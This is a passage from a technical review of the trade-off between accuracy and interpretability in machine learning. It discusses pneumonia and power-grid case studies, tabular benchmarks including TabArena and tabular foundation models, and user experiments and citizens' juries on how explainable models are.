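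The pneumonia model is small enough to check that way. It had learned the asthma pattern too, and a doctor could remove that pattern by flattening one graph. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also receive care earlier. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on this work, says that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern as well. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-learning system had not found it.

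Removing the asthma pattern would improve a hospital's decisions but would probably lower the model's AUC, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care. The figures in the table are for uncorrected models, which nobody should use to decide whom to send home.

When Caruana and colleagues also replaced exact values such as age with ranges chosen by doctors, the AUC of the model with pairs fell by about 0.01. The loss was modest, but it supports the worry that coarse data reduced the performance of the black boxes in the Broward comparison.

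### Failures in New York's power grid

Rudin's interest in interpretable models began with a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, records from a new program of manhole inspections, and accounts of electrical cables going back to the 1890s. These sources were hard to combine and contained many errors.

Rudin writes that the algorithms the team tried on a fixed version of the data differed in performance by at most 1%. Studying the results and reprocessing the data helped much more, exposing mistakes in the records and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. The most accurate models the team found were sparse, with a few clearly meaningful inputs that came out of this repeated cleaning. One such input might be the number of a manhole's recent repair tickets that mention smoke.

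This is the best example of her argument that interpretability can improve accuracy. It also partly answers the objection that a black box could overtake the simple model once the data are clean, since she says the sparse models were the most accurate. But her account omits the size of the improvement, what the 1% measured and which black boxes the team tried on the final data. The team published its process in 2010, before much of today's gradient-boosting software appeared. The project is good evidence that data preparation can matter more than the choice of algorithm, but weaker evidence about how a modern black box would compare.

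### What selected cases can show

The credit and hospital cases show that the trade-off is not universal, at least for the black boxes the researchers tried. They don't establish how often it occurs, because advocates of interpretable models selected them. Three of the four come from Rudin and her collaborators, and the fourth comes from researchers who had helped develop the additive method they were testing.

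The power grid is a partial exception. Rudin told Quanta Magazine (2023) that she knew nothing about interpretability when she worked on it, so she did not take on the project to prove a point, though she later chose to use it as an example.

Cases can also show what happens when people use a simple model, which comparing accuracy cannot. Rudin describes 2HELPS2B, a score that predicts seizures in critically ill patients. Doctors add one or two points for each of six warning signs, most of them brain wave patterns. The risk of seizure is below 5% at zero points and about 27% at two. She reports that the score is as accurate as black box models and that monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6% in hospitals that adopted it. Other changes at those hospitals may have contributed to the reduction, but the score was evidently simple enough for busy doctors to use.

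Results on another dataset from the 1990s pneumonia project favor the view that there is a trade-off. The neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77, a much larger gap than any in the table above. Caruana and colleagues report no additive model for that dataset, so it is unclear whether the gap came from requiring a readable model or only from requiring one as simple as logistic regression.

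## Benchmark comparisons on tabular data

Since the 1990s, researchers have compared simple and complex models across many datasets. They mostly agree that simple models perform nearly as well as complex ones on most tabular problems, but they disagree about the size of the gap. Their averages can also hide a few datasets on which simple models do very badly.

### One-rule classifiers and logistic regression

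In *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (1993), Robert Holte tested about the simplest model that learns from data. His program picks a single column and makes one prediction for each range of values in it, such as "predict default if the applicant has missed at least two payments". On most of the 16 datasets he tried, these rules were only a few percentage points less accurate than full decision trees. The result reflects the datasets as well as the rules, because a complex model can add little accuracy when one column is nearly enough.

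In a broader argument from 2006, David Hand showed that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of far more complex ones on a standard collection of datasets, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). A simple model that reaches 90% can still make noticeably more errors. Suppose predictive power means the errors a model avoids compared with always predicting the more common outcome. If that guess is wrong 30% of the time, a complex model is wrong 10% of the time and a simple one is wrong 12% of the time, the simple model has 90% of the complex one's power but makes a fifth more errors. Hand thought that much of the remaining advantage was an illusion, because the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. A bank's applicants next year, for example, will differ from those in its records,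 so a small advantage may disappear.

Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical prediction. They sorted the 282 comparisons by risk of bias, meaning whether flaws in the testing could have favored one side. In the 145 comparisons at low risk, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the 137 at high risk, machine learning did better by an average of 0.34 on a logarithmic scale, which would raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

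This suggests that careless testing accounts for much of the advantage that clinical researchers had reported for machine learning. But the estimated difference of zero is uncertain. If one method has an AUC of 0.75, the 95% confidence interval puts the other's between about 0.71 and 0.78, so the review cannot rule out a difference of 0.03 in either direction. Half of the studies had no more than about 1,250 patients, and small samples favor simple models.

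### A study of 90 datasets and its two headlines

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study of nearly 100 classification datasets by researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp. It reports that, for almost 70% of the datasets, people could use a more explainable model without losing accuracy. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) repeats the figure.

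The detailed results seem to contradict the popular claim that readable models tie or win on 70% of datasets. The best black box beat the best readable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%), and the readable model did at least as well on the other 28. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear. The popular claim may count very small losses as ties, or it may rely on accuracy, while the 69% comes from the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. Someone may also have mistakenly attributed the black boxes' percentage to the readable models. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the 70% figure is not reliable enough to cite.

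The size of the gap is more informative than the number of wins. The gap was small on most of the datasets. The less readable model was very far ahead on a few, and the readable model was far ahead on a few others.

The researchers defined "readable" strictly, allowing at most seven rules, tree nodes or logistic regression coefficients, a limit based on psychological research on how much people can hold in mind. The black boxes were random forests, support vector machines and neural networks with one hidden layer, plus very large versions of the readable models. The researchers didn't test generalized additive models or gradient-boosted trees, so both sides lacked their strongest candidates. They also picked the best model on each side by its score on the test data, which favors models that score well by chance. The black boxes had more candidates, and so more chances for this to happen.

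The gap tended to be smaller on noisier datasets, as Semenova, Rudin and their colleagues would expect, and larger where a straight boundary could not separate the two outcomes. The researchers also trained small models to copy the best black box's predictions instead of the original outcomes. On average these did slightly better than small models trained in the usual way, perhaps because the black box's predictions were less noisy than the outcomes themselves. A bank could therefore use a black box to train a better readable model, then make its decisions with the readable model alone.

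### Additive models against black boxes

A limit of seven elements excludes generalized additive models, which have become the strongest readable models on tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of them with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned all fourteen in 68,500 runs, about 245 for each model on each dataset. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

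The word "strict" makes this a modest claim, much like Rudin's denial that a trade-off is necessary. Kruschel and colleagues also judged interpretability themselves, by examining the models' graphs, so their study does not show how well other people would understand them.

The best-known additive model today is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), public software for the kind of model with pairwise terms that Caruana, Lou and colleagues used in their pneumonia study. Its place on a large benchmark gives a better idea of the size of the gap. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard that its maintainers update as new techniques appear. *Position* (2026) divides the benchmark's 51 datasets into 30 with two possible outcomes, eight with more than two and 13 with a numerical outcome.

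The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A method gains points by beating others on a dataset, and a lead of 400 points means that it should win about ten comparisons out of eleven. The default random forest has a rating of 1,000. A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the method's own, averaged over all the datasets. These were some of the ratings in 2025, with each method tuned and several versions of it combined:

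| Method | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,446 | 9.1% |
| EBM | 1,292 | 14.4% |

LightGBM's lead of 240 points over the EBM implies that it should win about 80% of their comparisons, but the margins are small. Suppose the EBM has an AUC of 0.850 on some dataset, so that its error (1 − AUC) is 0.150. With typical improvability, LightGBM would have an AUC of about 0.860, and the best method on that dataset about 0.872.

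Combining several EBMs also makes them harder to read. A single tuned EBM had a rating of 1,236, against 1,450 for a single tuned LightGBM, which gives LightGBM a similar expected win rate of about 77%. On these datasets, boosted trees have a small but fairly consistent lead over the best additive model. This result is less favorable to additive models than the ties in the pneumonia and hospital readmission data, but it is more representative because the benchmark's designers were not trying to show that readable models can win.

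### Interpretable models against one another

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues ran the largest comparison of interpretable models so far, on 216 real-world datasets. Of these, 137 were for regression, or predicting a number, such as how much a bank will lose on a loan. The other 79 were for classification into two groups, such as default or repayment. They tested nine methods on regression and seven on classification. Four methods were used for both tasks, so the study's count of sixteen includes only twelve different methods.

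They tuned every method separately on each dataset and restricted some to keep the models readable. Decision trees, for instance, could be at most six questions deep. They measured performance with R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, in regression and with the F1 score in classification.

The models ranked in a clear order on regression tasks. EBMs (sets of curves) came first, followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a single short formula), IGANN (an additive model built from neural networks) and a linear model with squares and products of the inputs. Decision trees, nearest neighbors and plain linear models ranked lower. The EBMs' lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant, even though the two take different forms.

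In classification, EBMs had a slight advantage, naive Bayes (a simple method that treats the inputs as independent) did badly, and the results of the methods in between overlapped. Billa and colleagues also tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size or linearity, to predict which method would do best. This worked fairly well for regression but almost never for classification.

One possible reason is that classification tolerates larger errors. A model that puts an applicant's risk of default at 60% when it is really 90% still predicts the right outcome, but when a model predicts a sum of money, the full size of its error counts against it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers repeated the analysis with the Brier score, which penalizes poor probabilities, and again found no stable order.

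Despite the overlap, different methods did best on different datasets, and on many of them the best method noticeably outperformed the worst. A bank that tries only one readable classifier and gets poor results may therefore need a different readable classifier rather than a black box.

The study also partly tests Hand's worry about changing conditions. In a second set of trials, the researchers made the test cases differ from the training cases, for example by leaving a quarter of the range of outcomes out of the training data. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN remained the best at regression, so their advantage over simpler models did not depend entirely on the test data resembling the training data.

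The researchers call the extra training time of some methods an "interpretability tax". A program that searches for provably optimal sparse trees took about 100 times as long as ordinary tree software. Its trees were much smaller but, if anything, slightly less accurate. Rudin complains that old algorithms such as CART give trees a bad reputation, but on these datasets, better search made the trees easier to read without making them more accurate.

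The more flexible readable methods also took ten to 100 times as long as the simplest ones. But in the TabArena results, an EBM with default settings trained in 4.7 seconds per 1,000 rows and CatBoost in 6.8, so "tax" is misleading if it suggests that black boxes are quicker. Billa and colleagues also measured computing time, which costs far less than the analysts' time that Crook and colleagues wanted to add to the trade-off.

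Billa and colleagues did not include any black-box models, so their study can help someone choose among readable models but cannot show how much accuracy they would lose by using one instead of a black box.

### Whether foundation models have widened the gap

Until recently, boosted trees were the strongest black-box models on tabular data. Tabular foundation models, an approach pioneered by TabPFN, now do better. TabPFN's developers trained the network on millions of artificial tables. To score a loan applicant, a bank gives the network its old loans, their outcomes and the new application. The network processes everything in one pass and returns a probability, without adjusting its weights. The first version could handle about 1,000 old loans, and TabPFN-2.5 can handle about 50,000.

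This creates a new obstacle to inspecting the model. Boosted trees trained on a bank's loans are a fixed set of rules, however long. A foundation model has no separate loan model to print out, because it computes how to use the past loans each time it makes a prediction.

The leaderboard has changed a lot since 2025. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a November report on a new group of these models, gives the standings among 109 entries. LimiX-2-1016 led with a rating of about 1,998, Kumo-Tabular had about 1,971, and Seldon was fourth with 1,904. *TabAbax* (2026), also from November, reports that Kumo-Tabular won 95% of its comparisons with the other methods on a slightly smaller version of the leaderboard.

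EBMs have not kept up with the leading methods. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, an undated secondary listing, ranks the EBM 16th, about 160 points behind LightGBM. If the EBM's rating is still near its 2025 value of 1,292, LimiX-2-1016 should beat it about 98% of the time, compared with 83% for the best method of 2025. This estimate is rough because ratings shift as methods are added.

The gap in rankings has widened because foundation models have pulled ahead of all other models, including boosted trees. The gap in accuracy is harder to judge because Elo counts wins and ignores their size, according to the definition in *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on a recent version of TabPFN. A model that beat the EBM by only 0.001 on every dataset would still be rated far above it.

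Additive models do better in some comparisons on small datasets. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) ranked six models on a set of regression problems. TabPFN, a foundation model, came first with an average rank of 1.6 and an EBM came second with 2.3, while XGBoost averaged 3.3. But the researchers used only datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten columns, which have the least structure for an additive model to miss.

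### Readable weights on an opaque network

Several groups have tried to make foundation models readable without losing their accuracy. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last step of a foundation model called TabICL. Their method, KernelICL, makes each prediction a weighted average of known outcomes:

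predicted risk = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here each y is 1 if an old loan defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid, and the weights w add up to 1. The network turns every application, old or new, into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. In the most readable versions, an old loan's weight depends only on its distance from the new application on this map. These distances are meaningful only if the network places old and new applications in the same way, so KernelICL sends the old loans through part of the network a second time, as if they were new.

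Suppose three old loans have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third defaulted. The predicted risk is 0.5 + 0.2 = 70%, and a loan officer can look up all three. The researchers measure how much there is to inspect with perplexity, which is roughly the number of old loans that effectively count, and is 2.8 here. If 10,000 loans had equal weights, it would be 10,000, too many for anyone to check. Users can concentrate the weights on fewer loans, but the researchers describe this as a trade-off with accuracy.

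On 55 datasets, KernelICL performed on par with existing foundation models.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, use a different last step. Their method, TICL³, works roughly as follows:

1. Fit one linear formula for the whole dataset to the foundation model's predictions.
2. For a new applicant, use the foundation model's embeddings to find the most similar old loans.
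3. Fit a second linear formula to the errors that the first one makes on those loans.
4. Add the two formulas and use the result to score the applicant.

TICL³ gives the applicant a single formula whose terms add up exactly to the score. The procedure closely resembles the post-hoc strategy that DARPA called model induction, except that the simple formula makes the decision, so the explanation always matches the score. Guaranteeing this match put TICL³ 1.1 percentage points behind the foundation model it was built on in 386 evaluations, but TICL³ still beat CatBoost in 266 of them.

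Whether such models count as interpretable depends on how much of the calculation a person must be able to follow. There is a reasonable case that they do, because the weights or coefficients actually produce the prediction, and lawyers and doctors often reason from similar past cases. A loan officer could challenge a refusal after seeing that it rested on three loans to businesses that had nothing in common with the applicant's.

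But the officer cannot see why the network rates two loans as similar, and most of the model's computation goes into that rating. In the pneumonia data, patients with asthma had a low risk of dying because they had received intensive care. KernelICL would probably compare a new asthmatic patient with earlier ones who had survived. The comparison would look sensible, and it would support sending the patient home. An additive model's graph for asthma shows the same pattern for all patients at once, so a doctor is much more likely to notice it.

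These methods are also unreliable for predicting how a change in an input would affect the score. An applicant whose formula adds two points for every $1,000 of income would not necessarily score two points higher by earning $1,000 more. The extra income would change the embedding, which could change the similar loans and therefore the formula. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the terms do not explain how each input affects the choice of similar cases.

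A related method, *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), has the same problem at a different step. It splits the internal activity of a neural network into separate features and predicts from a weighted sum of them. It then searches for a short rule that describes the cases in which each feature is most active, such as "unmarried and under 23". The sum is exact, but the rules are post-hoc descriptions that may cover only some of the cases, and for some features the search finds no rule. On one dataset, predictions used an average of 115 features.

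All three methods are better described as black boxes with a readable last step than as readable models. Because the model actually uses that step to produce its output, it is an improvement on an explanation that may not match the model. But the methods are weak evidence against the trade-off, because their accuracy still comes from a part that nobody can read.

### Additive models with outside help

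Jia and colleagues use a black box, TabPFN, only while building the model, to choose which inputs an additive model should combine. They mask different groups of columns, measure how TabPFN's predictions change, and add the groups that most often matter jointly to an EBM as extra terms. Across 79 small datasets, these choices generally led to better predictions than the EBM's usual way of picking pairs. TabPFN plays no part in the final predictions, so a reader can follow all of the finished model, although some of its terms combine three inputs and are hard to draw on a flat page.

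*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, a method that avoids such combined terms. It gives an input several curves and uses simple conditions to choose among them. In data on bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with a single peak around midday. A black-box model, by default a set of boosted trees, helps find the conditions during training. On the rental data, CALM recovered 83% of the accuracy gain that pairwise terms give an additive model. Across 24 datasets, it never did worse than a plain additive model and matched or beat an EBM with pairwise terms on more than half.

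Koike (2026), in *BAM*, thinks that EBMs are already too complicated. Their graphs can be so jagged that an expert cannot compare them with what is known about the subject. His alternative, the bivariate additive model, allows each term only a single smooth hill or valley over two inputs. He used 15 of these terms and tested the model on six datasets. Two of them show how much the cost of simplicity can vary:

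| Model | Bicycle rentals (typical error) | Diabetes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.825 |
| EBM without pairs | 99.8 | 0.829 |
| Bivariate additive model | 66.0 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 0.831 |

A clinic would lose almost nothing by using logistic regression on diabetes, but the same choice would nearly triple the error on bicycle rentals. On the rentals, the bivariate model does much better than an EBM without pairs, but its error is still a third larger than that of the EBM with pairs, whose graphs Koike considers unreadable. If he is right, an EBM's benchmark result overstates how well a readable model can perform.

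### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers summarize their results. Elhadri and colleagues tested several standard models on seven datasets. The table compares two readable ones with XGBoost, using F1 scores averaged over the possible outcomes.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
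| Customer churn | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

If an analyst uses the better readable model on each dataset, the median gap is 0.036 and the largest is 0.190. The last two datasets raise the mean to 0.061. It is fair to call the median gap small and the gap on gesture recognition huge. With logistic regression alone, the largest gap would be 0.616. The trees may also be hard to read, since a tree that does well on the half-million rows of forest data is probably very large.

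Tuning can also change which model performs best. IGANN's developers reported that it could outperform EBMs, whereas Billa and colleagues found that EBMs did better at regression. They think this is because the earlier study had set the number of pairwise terms in the EBM to zero. Kruschel and colleagues tuned every model, but an earlier comparison in the same line of research, described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, used default or recommended settings. Both policies can be fair, but tuning shows how well a model can perform, while default or recommended settings show how well it performs for someone with little time to tune it.

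The results also depend on the choice of datasets. The INSEAD study, Billa and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues are less independent than they look, because all three drew on the same public collection, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. The INSEAD researchers kept its simulated datasets, while Billa and colleagues removed them because a method that suits the underlying equation would have an unfair advantage. A collection of small, old datasets also tends to make simple models look good.

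Researchers also sometimes take "no significant difference" to mean "equal". Suppose a black box is half a percentage point more accurate than a readable model, and their predictions differ for 6% of applicants. With 1,000 applicants in the test set, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so a significance test would usually miss the gap. The test set would need about 9,600 applicants for the gap to reach two standard errors.

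An accuracy gap too small to detect can still be expensive. Suppose a national lender decides on two million applications a year, using a readable model that is half a percentage point less accurate than a black box. The readable model makes 10,000 extra mistakes. If 4,000 of these are loans that default, at a loss of $5,000 each, and 6,000 are refusals of people who would have repaid, at $500 each in lost profit, it costs the lender an extra $23 million a year. The lender might still prefer it if staff can use it to catch a data error that would have cost more. A credit union with 2,000 applications a year would make ten extra mistakes and lose about $23,000, which could easily be less than the cost of checking a black box.

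## Experiments and surveys that test the explainability axis with people

In most benchmarks, researchers measure how well models predict but assume how explainable they are. They label small trees and linear models readable and forests opaque, then compare their accuracy. A few groups have had people use models of both kinds, then tested their understanding of the models or asked them about it. Only some of the results support the chart's ordering, although most of the experiments measured something narrower than understanding.

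### Teachers, property workers and four kinds of system

Bell and colleagues studied two decisions that public officials might make with a model's help. In the first, a school predicts which students will fail, using 1,044 student records from Portugal, and can offer extra tutoring to a quarter of the students. In the second, a tax office in King County, Washington, predicts which houses are worth at least $645,000, using 21,613 sales, and can send assessors to a quarter of the houses.

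The researchers recruited 168 people who worked in schools for the first study and 168 who worked in real estate for the second. Each participant used one black box and one readable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, either alone or with SHAP, a post-hoc method that shows how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. The readable model was a decision tree or a linear regression. Everyone saw which inputs mattered most to the model overall. Users of the tree also saw its diagram, and users of the regression also saw its formula. Users of the plain forest saw nothing more.

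Participants predicted how each system would classify a particular student or house, and they named the input that was most important to the system overall. They also rated how well they understood each system and how confusing they found it.

On the first task, the researchers found no significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models in either study (p = 0.296 in both). They conclude that black boxes may be as explainable to users as interpretable models. But each participant answered only one such question per system, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

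Grouping the systems into two categories also hides differences among them. In the housing study, people with the plain forest were significantly worse at predicting its output than people with the tree were at predicting the tree's. People with the forest and SHAP did best, but their lead over the tree was not significant. In the student study, the plain forest did best, again without a significant lead over the tree. The regression did poorly in both studies. A single position for "random forests" on the horizontal axis would be wrong for at least one of them.

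The second task produced larger differences. The table shows the share of users who named the most important input, calculated from answer counts.

| System | Students | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78% | Under 40% |
| Linear regression | 94% | 85% |
| Random forest alone | 87% | 63% |
| Random forest with SHAP | 96% | 85% |

Bell and colleagues again report no significant difference between black-box and readable models, with p-values of 0.087 for students and 0.108 for houses. The housing p-value looks too high for the size of the gap. Three quarters of the black-box users in that study chose the house's grade, evidently the right answer for the forest, while at most 63% of the readable models' users could have been right. The black boxes therefore probably did have an advantage on this task, but only because the tree's users did worse. The regression's users did as well as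 those given the forest with SHAP, and better than those given the forest alone.

### Why the tree misled its users

Many users of the tree mistakenly assumed that the most important input was the one in the first question, at the root, or in one of the last questions before a leaf. A common way to measure an input's importance is to add up the reduction in error from every question that uses it. Suppose the root asks about living area and reduces error by ten percentage points, while three later questions about the house's grade reduce it by five, four and three points. Grade is then more important overall, although it never appears at the root.

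The other reason Bell and colleagues give is information overload. About a third of the responses showed confusion, and in both studies people found the readable systems more confusing than the black boxes. In the student study, confused users were much worse at predicting a system's output, except with the plain forest. That exception is based on only 14 people.

Both explanations are plausible, but the second task was a strange test of understanding. The answer was already on the screen, because the system shaded each input by its overall importance. Users of the plain forest only had to read the shading, while users of the tree also saw a diagram that seemed to give a different answer. The result is a useful warning for display designers, but it doesn't show that people understand a forest as well as a tree. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that the question confused some participants,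 who named the input that mattered most in the case they were looking at.

### Whether the black boxes were more accurate

Bell and colleagues also measured accuracy, as well as precision among the top 25% of cases, which suits an office with limited staff. To calculate precision, they ranked every case by predicted risk or value, took the top quarter, and counted how many really were failing students or expensive houses.

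| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
| XGBoost | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 87% | 74% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |

The best black box and the best readable model were within about a point of each other on accuracy in both studies. A black box had a clear lead only on precision for houses, where XGBoost was seven points ahead of the tree. This lead is one of the main reasons Bell and colleagues say a black box can be both the most accurate and the most explainable option. But participants used the random forest instead of XGBoost, and the random forest's precision was the same as the tree's.

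The seven-point gap may also be an error. About a quarter of the houses were worth $645,000 or more, so an office that inspects exactly a quarter of the houses should have nearly equal precision and recall (the share of all expensive houses that it catches). The two figures match closely for most of the models, but XGBoost has a precision of 85% and a recall of 77%, which can't both be right unless the office inspects less than a quarter of the houses. Measured by recall, the best black box leads the best readable model by three points.

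### The order in which medical students put the models

Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, set out to replace charts like DARPA's with measurements. They combined several published versions into one typical ordering, which runs from deep neural networks (most accurate, least explainable) through ensembles, support vector machines and decision trees to linear regression (least accurate, most explainable).

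They then trained one model of each kind to detect heart disease from 13 facts about each of 303 patients, and another of each kind to detect tumors in 3,762 brain scans. For each problem, about 100 medical students looked at a picture of how each model had reached a particular prediction and rated the explanation from 1 to 7, without knowing how accurate the models were. The table gives the median ratings.

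| Technique | Heart: accuracy | Heart: rating | Scans: accuracy | Scans: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |

Herm and colleagues conclude that the models fall into three groups rather than along a smooth curve: tree-based models at the top, linear regression and support vector machines in the middle, and neural networks at the bottom. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* (Wanner, Herm and colleagues, 2021), an earlier conference paper from the same team, also found that the trade-off is much less gradual than people assume and varies by application.

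The heart results support DARPA's chart more than the title suggests. Four of the five techniques follow the chart's pattern, with the explainability rating rising at each step as accuracy falls, although the random forest and the support vector machine are in the reverse of their usual order. (The differences in accuracy among those four were not statistically significant.) Linear regression breaks the pattern because it was the least accurate model, yet the students found it harder to follow than a decision tree. It is also a poor example of how well a readable model can perform, since it was right on 44% of the scans, and calling every scan healthy would have been right on 55%.

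The random forest's high rating is even less reliable. The students rated a picture that showed only some of its 100 trees, and Herm and colleagues suspect that this is why the forest was rated almost as highly as a single tree. The partial picture looked like a single tree, but nobody could retrace the forest's prediction from it.

Herm and colleagues found stronger evidence for the same point in a second experiment, in which they added different post-hoc explanations to the neural network for brain scans. 98 medical students gave the network a median rating of 2 when it came with no explanation. The rating rose to 6 when the display highlighted the area of the scan that had led to the prediction, and also when it showed similar scans with their predictions. It was only 3 when the display showed the areas that the network relied on in general.

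The network was identical each time, so a well-chosen picture raised its rating from the bottom of the scale to the decision tree's rating on the much simpler heart data. If explainability means how good an explanation seems to users, a model's position on the chart's horizontal axis depends more on the display than on the learning technique. But Herm and colleagues did not measure the students' understanding or whether the explanations helped them make better diagnoses.

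### Predicting a model's output and catching its mistakes

Comparing a decision tree with a forest changes several things at once, including the model's shape, size and display. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) kept the predictions constant and varied only what people could see. In its four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression.

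The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The two versions were almost equally accurate, and their rounded predictions were the same for the ordinary apartments in the test. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. In the first experiment, each participant practiced on ten apartments. For each of 12 new ones, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

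People who saw the two-input formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions than anyone else. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a small, visible model is easier to understand, at least in the sense of being easier to predict. People who saw the eight-input formula did worse than those who saw no formula.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect of size in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to work out the output of models that researchers usually consider interpretable, and to say how it would change if the input changed slightly. People were less accurate when a model needed more operations to produce its output. This could also explain why the linear regression did badly on Bell and colleagues' prediction task, since following a tree three questions deep takes three comparisons,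 while a formula with eight inputs takes eight multiplications and eight additions.

However, understanding the model did not improve people's decisions. Participants would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's predictions, but those who saw the two-input formula followed the predictions no more closely than those who saw an eight-input black box. In the first experiment, participants who saw the formula did report slightly more confidence in the model.

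The experiment included a fictional apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula, including the amount added for each bathroom, corrected the prediction less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

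They suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with the formula became better at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The problem therefore seems to be a lack of attention that a better display can largely fix.

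The "black box" in these experiments was a linear regression with its formula hidden, so the experiments do not compare simple models with complex ones. They cannot show whether people would understand a neural network as well as a decision tree. But they do undermine the assumption, common among supporters of readable models, that a person who can see how a model works will notice when it is wrong.

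### What people choose when they have to give something up

Other researchers have asked which side of the trade-off the public prefers. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues organized two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the question.

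The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and assessing offenders' risk of committing another crime. For each, they chose one of three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. System B, a random forest, was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. System C, a deep learning system, was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

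| System | Stroke | Kidneys | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: least accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: in between | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: most accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought an accurate result mattered more to a patient than the reasons for it. One compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve, and they doubted there was one best person for a job anyway. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and wanted offenders to be able to discuss the decision. The choice of witnesses may have contributed to the contrast. Those for the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, whereas those for the other cases would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions.

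*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion from seven studies with 2,475 people in total. When the researchers did not mention a trade-off, participants wanted explanations for most uses of AI. They wanted them most for parole decisions and least for organizing photographs. In another study, participants rated the importance of explanations for systems that were 60% to 90% accurate, and the average rating stayed above 3.7 out of 5.

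In two further studies, participants used a slider to trade accuracy against explainability. One end stood for a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and the other end for the reverse. Participants leaned towards accuracy, and somewhat more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, such as a vaccine in short supply. People had cared most about explanations under these same conditions when they could have them without giving up accuracy.

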